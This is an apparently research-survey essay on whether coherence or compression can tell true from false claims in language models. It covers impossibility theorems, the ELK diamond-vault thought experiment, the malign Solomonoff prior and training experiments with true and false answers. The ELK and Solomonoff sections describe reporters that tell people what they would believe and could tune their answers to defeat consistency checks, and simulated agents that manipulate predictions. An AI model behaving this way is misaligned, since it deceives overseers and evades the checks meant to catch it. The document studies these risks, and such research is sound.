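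This leaves open whether some measure of coherence could rank sets of claims correctly when everything else is equal. Several philosophers have proposed measures, and Tomoji Shogenji's, from 1999, is closely related to compression. It divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the number of bits saved by encoding the claims together instead of one by one. For example, if two claims each have a probability of 1/8 and are both true with a probability of 1/16, encoding them separately takes 6 bits and encoding them together takes 4. This saves 2 bits, so Shogenji's measure is 2², or 4.

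Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that neither this measure nor any other that depends only on the probabilities of the claims can do the job. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a short version of the proof. They assume independent witnesses who are all equally reliable. The reliability r is 1 minus the ratio between a witness's chance of reporting a false claim and the chance of reporting a true one, so a useless witness has r = 0 and a perfect one r = 1. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is

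a₀ / Σ aᵢ (1 − r)ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n. They then compare two sets of three claims:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, given reports (r = 0.9) | All true, given reports (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the witnesses are good, the main danger is a single false report, and set A is more exposed to it. When they are poor, two false reports are also a serious possibility, and set B is more exposed to that. A measure that ranks A as more coherent is therefore wrong for good witnesses, and one that ranks B as more coherent is wrong for poor ones. Both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so a difference in priors cannot explain the reversal.

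The result does not cover every case. When two pairs of claims have the same prior probability of both being true, the more coherent pair is always more probable under the measures then in use. For larger sets, Bovens and Hartmann think the most doubtful assumption is that one can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a similar theorem from a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each is either perfectly reliable or a guesser who makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior, and the listener doesn't know which. Take one claim with a prior probability of 0.1 and another with 0.5. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, agreement raises the two probabilities to 0.33 and 0.60. If the chance is 50%, it raises them to 0.93 and 0.90, which reverses their order. Shogenji's measure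 rates agreement on the claim with the lower prior as more coherent, so it fails in the first situation, and a measure with the opposite ranking fails in the second. A measure avoids both failures only if it gives the two cases the same value, in which case it cannot distinguish them. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, Olsson lets the prior probability of the claims vary, because he holds that coherence depends on it.

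These theorems rule out a measure that is always right, but not one that is usually right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence that the proofs rely on. Incoherence is also still a good reason to look for a mistake. But all the positive results hold only if the witnesses have not, in Olsson's words, "fudged their story into agreement". A thousand answers from one language model all come from the same parameters, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent witnesses.

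### A reporter that says what people would believe

A deceiver can also produce falsehoods by saying whatever the listener would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse this possibility using an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to represent what happens in the room, including whether a thief has tampered with the camera. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

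Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would conclude and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead people. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

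Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training favour the translator, and one option is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the human model has a fixed length, and the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, the entry for "diamond" has to state which arrangements of atoms count as one. They make this precise with an example set in the Game of Life, where the translator has to store the full cell pattern of every object that people can name. Its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns, while the length of the human model grows more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the human simulator, which misleads people, is the shorter program.

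A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator must work through a person's model of the world to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if human reasoning about the training questions is fairly easy to imitate, the simulator's running time stays the same as the predictor grows. A translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to read a large number of them for each answer. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive, because harder training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

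*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses penalizing inconsistency between answers about different situations, which comes closest to the idea that lies conflict with each other. Suppose an innocent-looking action is a step toward hacking the camera. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the action does would consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but it reports both together in only 0.5%. If the two were independent, as they are in the predictor, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The negative correlation arises because the simulator reasons backward from the footage, so a trainer could penalize it.

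But a dishonest reporter could anticipate the check and adjust its answers until the correlation disappears. To do this, it would need to know where the human model goes wrong. A model twice the size of the human one might be enough to find these errors, and running it would take little computation compared with translating from a predictor a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They describe this argument, which is close to the alternative-systems objection, as far from watertight.

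An appendix to the report proposes a way to "use consistency to compress the reporter (and the predictor)". The trainer would specify only part of the reporter and fill in the rest with whatever makes its answers consistent. A few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, might be enough to pick out the right arrangement of quarks, so the dictionary entry could be short. This works only if the trainer can describe a family of possible reporters that excludes the human simulator, and the report leaves open whether such a family exists.

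The proposal to compress the predictor's state came later, from a competition in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a second model that would shorten the state until it could still be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. A reporter given the shortened state would find it harder to work out what a person watching the footage would think. The counterexample is a compressor that simulates the person itself and encodes what they would believe, including their mistakes, in as few bits as possible. This code is shorter than one that allows honest translation because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning for people. The simplest version of this compressor would have to enumerate every possible world, so it may be impossible to run. The Alignment Research Center expects the best practical compressor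 to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

The counterexamples show that a short or consistent reporter need not be honest, even when an honest one is available. They are worst-case thought experiments, and they do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Could the Solomonoff prior favour manipulators?

The Solomonoff prior gives weight to many programs that nobody would think of writing. Paul Christiano has argued that some of the short ones would contain agents who deliberately manipulate the predictions, and Xu explains the argument in detail.

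The Solomonoff prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program that simulates an entire universe can have more weight than one that describes a single room. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a method for reading off an output might take about 16 bytes. For a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, Xu gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Such beings could realize that someone in another universe is using the prior to make decisions, and that their own universe's output affects the predictions. They could then simulate that person's world and make their output match what the person observes. After years of correct predictions, they could change the output just before the person makes an important decision.

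Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one which stays correct. An explicit instruction to deceive would add length, just as the instruction to move down one place took 20 extra bits, but Xu's program contains no such instruction. The simulated beings form the plan through their own reasoning while the program runs, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not exclude this, because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and the beings may need only one error.

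Xu also considers the objections that beings with different aims would cancel each other out and that simulating other universes would take them too much computing. He answers that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision, and that some universes would have computing power to spare. The objections and his answers are all speculative.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, narrows the dispute to comparing two lengths. A program that simulates our universe honestly must also specify where the observer is, since the data could equally have come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The manipulators would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so their program gets most of this information without extra bits, but it has to include the laws of their own universe instead. The argument works if those laws take fewer bits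 than the observer's location, and nobody knows whether they do.

Wyeth had long thought that Solomonoff induction would be right to give weight to such a simulation if the evidence supported it. He now accepts that it doesn't account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, which could lead it to give strange explanations too much weight. He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about other universes. Important moments that take few bits to specify also become rarer with time, so an observer who sees no interference should slowly come to expect none.

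In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's formula to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. A commenter on Wyeth's essay is more optimistic and suggests limiting the length and running time of the programs, which keeps a similar bound on errors and makes the predictor computable. Another commenter replies that such a limit would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses, because simulating it takes far too long. The predictor would then have to use whatever faster program fit the data, and the bound on its total error would not guarantee that this program has no goals of its own.

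## Do models trained on true and false answers come to prefer the true ones?

An ideal compressor would favour true answers over random errors, but would barely favour them over a coherent falsehood. Language model training doesn't search for the shortest program, so only experiments can show whether it has the same effect. Krestnikov tested this on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. Krestnikov has since withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper, but online summaries often repeat them.

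### A right and a wrong solution to every problem

The main training set has 5,000 problems, including algebra, differentiation and arithmetic. Each appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. A random error replaces one step with a plausible but wrong result, such as 2x + 11. A coherent error comes from a false rule that applies to every problem of its type. If the rule multiplies out a(b + c) as ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5.

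Krestnikov trained transformers (the usual architecture for language models) in four sizes, from 3.5 to 86 million parameters, on these sets. The models started from random parameters, so anything they learned about algebra came from text that was wrong half the time. The question is how the trained models divide their probability between right and wrong solutions.

### Counting every wrong answer

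The obvious test is to count how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters did this in 87.4% of comparisons.

That number can be high even if the model has no preference for the truth. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong ones together are just as likely. Krestnikov calls this effect mass splitting, because the errors divide their probability mass among themselves.

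The corrected share removes it by counting all the wrong solutions together:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)).

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. Krestnikov also measured this share on a second training set, in which each problem appears with only one solution, either right or wrong.

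| Parameters | Comparisons won, random errors, main set | Corrected share, random errors, main set | Corrected share, random errors, second set | Corrected share, coherent errors, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

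At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has an advantage of about nine points over random errors on both sets. Comparisons with a single error exaggerate this advantage three- to fourfold. Smaller models show no preference for the correct solution on the main set, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the effect appears at every scale.

A small model can have a low share without preferring errors, because a model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers, which lowers its score. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, which should have produced a share of 100%, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smallest models.

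Models did not prefer correct solutions to coherent errors on either set. On the main set, they preferred the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, depending on model size. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov took such values as evidence that models prefer the truth less often than chance. But the coherent errors happened to be slightly shorter, which tends to make a string more probable. For solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, and Krestnikov withdrew this claim too.

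When the models had to write out answers, those with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of problems if trained with random errors and 35.5% if trained with coherent errors. Mass splitting also affects this test, because the models always chose the most probable next token. A correct answer with a probability of 30% would be chosen over seven wrong answers with 10% each, even though the wrong answers total 70%.

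In one variant, the false rules contradicted each other, making sums one too high and differences two too low. The correct solution won 49.0% of comparisons in the smallest models, which is chance, since each problem had only one wrong answer. Although the errors were inconsistent, they were predictable, which was apparently enough to keep the correct solution from gaining an advantage. In another variant, Krestnikov added steps that checked the coherent errors against results from other areas of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% at 86 million, up from 51.4%. This would fit the argument that independent evidence restores the advantage of true answers, but there is no corrected share for this variant, so the size of any real preference is unknown.

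### Two failed tests of compression

The minimum description length principle predicts the advantage over random errors, but other mechanisms could also produce it. Krestnikov therefore made the false answers progressively harder to describe. If compression were the cause, each increase in difficulty should have strengthened the models' preference for the correct answers.

In one experiment, Krestnikov used up to ten false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Recording which of ten rules was used takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per problem, on top of the bits for the rules themselves. The share of comparisons that the correct solution won rose from 79.1% with two rules to 90.1% with ten, as predicted. But ten rules also produce more distinct wrong answers to each problem. The corrected share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%, so the apparent gain came from mass splitting. The experiment used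 the smallest models, for which the corrected share is least reliable, so the fall may mean little.

The other experiment, which included the larger models, used one deterministic rule that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the training data rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. But the models learned the larger tables poorly, so they could not predict which wrong answer would appear and spread their probability over several. Corrected for this, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes.

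Krestnikov also compressed the solutions with gzip. Correct solutions shrank to 16.27% of their original size and those with random errors to 16.39%, while solutions with coherent errors and the corresponding correct solutions differed by only 0.02 percentage points. Across nine training conditions, models tended to prefer the correct solution more often when the gap in compressibility was larger (a rank correlation of 0.67). But adding rules both makes the text more varied and splits the probability of the errors, so it raises both the gap and the rate at which models prefer the correct solution. For the five conditions that varied the number of rules, the correlation with the corrected share was −0.90, although five conditions are too few to establish a reversal. The third withdrawn claim was that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system.

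The experiment with stored constants also produced an exception to the result for coherent errors. With a single constant, each problem has only one wrong answer, which follows a simple rule. Yet the models still favored the correct answer, at 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% from the smallest of the four model sizes to the largest. Length can't explain this, because the right and wrong solutions differed by less than 0.05 tokens on average. Nobody knows which property of this rule led models to favor the correct answer when they did not with the other rules.

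### A false rule that the model can learn

A later experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only how predictable the choice among them was. In the easiest version, the wrong answer is the true product plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determines which offset applies. If the offset for the digit 3 is +4, for example, 23 × 7 becomes 165 instead of 161. In harder versions, the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers determines the offset. In another version, the choice depends on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned to predict it.

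Krestnikov trained larger models for this experiment, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The corrected share always counted the same set of about 17 or 18 wrong answers per problem. At 474 million parameters the results were:

| What determines the wrong answer | Corrected share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
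| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

A model without a preference would score between 50% and 51.3%. The largest models still showed the contrast, scoring 56.6% for a random draw and 43.7% for the single digit.

In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the single digit picks out, the correct answer still held about 64% of the probability at equal length, so it would be wrong to conclude that models come to prefer a false rule once they can learn it. Together, the two shares imply that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the total, the selected wrong answer 24%, and all the other wrong answers 32%. The model had only partly learned the false rule. Its score may have dropped below 50% because it leaned toward the false system or because it was less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov did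 not keep the data needed to distinguish these explanations. The training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally competent.

The experiments support the conclusion that models largely fail to filter out false answers they can predict, whereas unpredictable errors lose a modest amount of probability. They don't establish that compression is the reason, because a choice that depends on one digit is easier to predict and also takes fewer bits to store, and the experiment changes both together. Either way, it is hard to detect falsehoods by their code length, because a model trained on a predictable mistake can assign it about as short a code as the truth.

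Krestnikov also tested real text by changing the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs. When all the replacements followed one fixed mapping, the original paragraph won only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so here too the model did not favor the original over a consistent substitution. With random replacements the original won about 70%, but this result cannot show whether the model preferred the truth. A typical paragraph had eight replacements, each with many alternatives, so the original would have won nearly every time even if the model only followed frequencies. Counting all the alternatives did not work either, because paragraphs with a single replacement had about 2,800 of them, and even a model trained on unaltered text gave the correct one just 5.6% of the total probability.

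### Majority votes and hidden rules

Mass splitting distorts a measurement, but it can also make a model more accurate than its sources. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model sampling at low temperature can outperform sources that make random mistakes. Low-temperature sampling strongly favours the model's most probable outputs, which amounts to taking a majority vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the model sampled from its unadjusted probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

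So a model can give mostly true answers without shifting any probability toward the truth. This explains much of the difference in written answers between Krestnikov's models, but not the corrected share of 59%, which already counts all the errors together. The studies' results may differ because correct algebra follows a rule, whereas invented facts have to be memorized one by one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Abreu and colleagues also point out that non-experts often share their misconceptions. When they do, a majority vote fails for the same reason as agreement among witnesses who all believe a popular error.

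*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) provides the nearest independent parallel to the result for random errors. Liu and Lu trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 (starting again from 0 after 112), with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. At 80%, the true rule accounts for 20% of the answers, while any fixed shift of it accounts for less than 1%. The networks learned the rule, but memorized errors obscured it in their output. When Liu and Lu broke down each neuron's weights into waves and kept only the strongest frequency, the networks answered new problems almost perfectly. The experiment had no coherent errors, so it can't confirm the other half of Krestnikov's result.

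*To grok or not to grok* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of task, found that penalizing large parameters can make a network give the true answer even to problems that were given wrong answers in training. Such a network learns the rule and treats the errors as noise, much as a two-part code would.

More direct evidence for compression comes from outside this setting. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with ideal compressors that minimize L(H) + L(D | H). As the amount of training data grew, both moved in the same order from simple but misleading shortcuts to more complex features. Compression may therefore be a good account of what networks learn in general. But it also predicts that networks with little training data will first learn short false rules, such as that the largest city is the capital.

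### How often and from whom

When an error is predictable, its frequency quickly outweighs any preference for the truth. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's second set followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% followed it, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors swayed the models less. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the probability, but the models with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. Differences in length explain part of that excess, since the share was 31.4% for solutions of equal length.

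Models that have already learned the facts start giving false answers only at a higher share of false training data. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 topics. Some statements were true, and the others always gave the same false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, in 27–33% when half were, and in more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming visibly more uncertain. This is a problem for methods that look for uncertainty.

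How well a false claim fits with other knowledge also matters. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically began to adopt invented facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents asserting them. Less plausible claims needed more documents, and more varied ones. This agrees with the intuition that a falsehood is harder to maintain when it conflicts with many known facts, but it also shows that enough repetition can overcome the difficulty.

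If two claims are equally common and no other knowledge favours either, a model may keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of biographies of invented people that disagreed on one fact, such as the university a person attended. They estimated the next-token entropy at each layer. It approached 0 in the final layers of a model trained on only one version, but rose toward 1, the entropy in bits of a fair coin flip, in a model trained on both.

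Real documents also contain clues to their reliability, and a model can reduce its loss by learning them. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, together with examples of how the chatbots behaved. The models learned to repeat the description from the source whose claims matched the examples more often. Models trained on conflicting claims also tend to adopt those written in the style of newspapers or scientific reports. *Formality is Favored* (2024) similarly proposes that this is because such texts agree more often with the rest of the training data.

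Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, express this idea in bits. Suppose half the documents contain only true claims and the other half contain claims picked at random. A model that can infer the kind of document from the first claim can save up to 1 bit in predicting the next. Their small transformers learned to distinguish the two kinds. "True" in this experiment means only that a claim is the most frequent one about its subject, so a popular misconception would count as true.

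Ravfogel and colleagues report that two events from the same news article are both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict, which they offer as evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. But labels of this type record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article honestly reported that a merger did not happen, the merger would also be labelled "certainly false", so the finding is weak evidence that false claims cluster.

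Repetition can also override a model's preference for reliable sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put conflicting claims into the prompts of 13 models. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed this preference.

Longer training on ordinary text does not steadily make a model better at following the truth either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the OLMo3 models saved during training. Each version was given obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, then asked to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models switched back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true, even after trillions of tokens. Their training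 loss looked stable over the same period, so two versions of a model can compress text about equally well and still differ in whether they follow what is true or what sounds true.

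## Can a search for the most mutually consistent answers find the true ones?

A model learns predictable mistakes along with the facts, so it can mislabel a single claim even when it is highly confident. But true claims support each other, so a set of labels might be more informative than any one of them. Several methods therefore search for the most consistent way to label many claims "true" or "false", without using any labels known to be correct.

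### A probe that only has to be consistent

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the first well-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations at the last token of each. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the final word. The probe computes a probability p₊ that the first statement is true and a probability p₋ that the second is. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

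[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertain probabilities. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, and the pair (1, 0) has a loss of 0.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still carried information that the answers no longer reflected, and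 a lie detector would need such information.

The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of statements is true. If the probabilities add up to 1, swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, satisfies the formula as well as truth does. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 for questions with the property, and 0 and 1 for the rest, has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that a real probe could read the property from the activations, and in practice the outcome depends on which properties are most prominent there.

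Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to film reviews that the probes had to classify as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, the probes predicted her opinion, but they may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice. Another experiment avoided that problem with a prompt in which Alice named the topics of short texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and they were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

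The consistency requirement also seems to have contributed little to the method's success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, made similar predictions without it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, but it acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after normalization may not be knowledge.

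Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency requirements would solve the problem. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge, so a search for consistent answers could find them instead of knowledge, just as training could produce a human simulator instead of an honest reporter.

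### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that is closer to compression. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from each other. It gives a labelled set of claims D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D),

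where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. To find each probability, ICM puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt, followed by xᵢ, and reads off the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ. The sum is the mutual predictability of the set. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true, and the constant α, usually 50, sets the relative weight of the two parts.

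A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, too many to try. ICM uses a variant of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck:

1. Label about eight claims at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, whether or not it already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try all consistent labels for that pair of claims and keep the ones with the highest score.
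4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T) and otherwise undo it.
5. Lower T and return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after a thousand steps, which reduces the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 from 82% to 21%. The search can correct early mistakes because it can return to claims it has already labelled. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

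Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- A: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- B: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- C: Hacking unit tests (automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- D: Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of A and B must be true, and exactly one of C and D. The table uses invented probabilities to show how four of the sixteen possible labelings might score with α = 50.

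| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the other three | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The last row scores highest, although it is absurd. Labels that are all "True" are extremely predictable, and the penalty for the two contradictory pairs (the formula counts each pair twice) is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone leaves many contradictions, so step 3 removes them directly. Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one of their datasets, but rarely did so on another.

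Once the rules exclude the last row, the correct labels rank highest. Their exact opposites, in the second row, are equally consistent and rank lower only because the model already associates honesty with harmlessness.

### How accurate were the labels?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels that ICM produced and compared them with CCS probes and with models fine-tuned on external labels.

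| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question that invites a misconception true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca: is this reply more helpful and harmless than that one? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels were the correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and were individual crowd workers' judgements for Alpaca. Without examples or fine-tuning, the Llama models scored about 48%, 60% and 50%.

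In another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on the correct labels. The model had evidently learned cues in pretraining that the annotators missed, and the search made those cues usable without anyone pointing them out.

ICM's remaining errors are probably not random. Wen and colleagues made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked less well as examples for the model. They suspect ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's wrong labels tend to be stable errors, and checking them against the other labels won't expose them.

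Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's model Claude 4 Sonnet. The method labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies during further training. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, and they don't measure how many of the replies were true.

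Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Labels based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent, but the model's representation of the task doesn't connect the sun with poetic quality. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning concepts that the model readily applies to the task as described. ICM can therefore find the true answers only if they are mutually consistent and truth is salient to the model.

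### Does coherence explain the gain?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the tasks with much simpler methods. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. The examples apparently showed the model what kind of task it was, even though their labels carried no information.

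A somewhat better method uses the model's own predictions as labels for the examples in the next round of prompts, and removes contradictions between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the gap, or 91–99% with fine-tuning. It never calculates mutual predictability, although each round may increase it indirectly. A researcher who supervised follow-up work commented on the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the results had made them more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

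The consistency rule used for the TruthfulQA result also leaked information about the correct labels. If two answers to a question had the same correct label, the search had to give them the same label. For example, London and Saint Petersburg are both wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the model can identify London as wrong because it is a capital, the search must also reject Saint Petersburg, even if the model can't judge that answer. Nobody knows how much of the 90.9% is due to this leak.

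Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce two of the results using the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the blog posts, it peaked near 65% and fell to about 60%. Someone without correct labels couldn't measure accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved by about ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all. This suggests that the unsupervised methods elicit what a model already represents but don't teach it new facts.

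### Coherence as a code length

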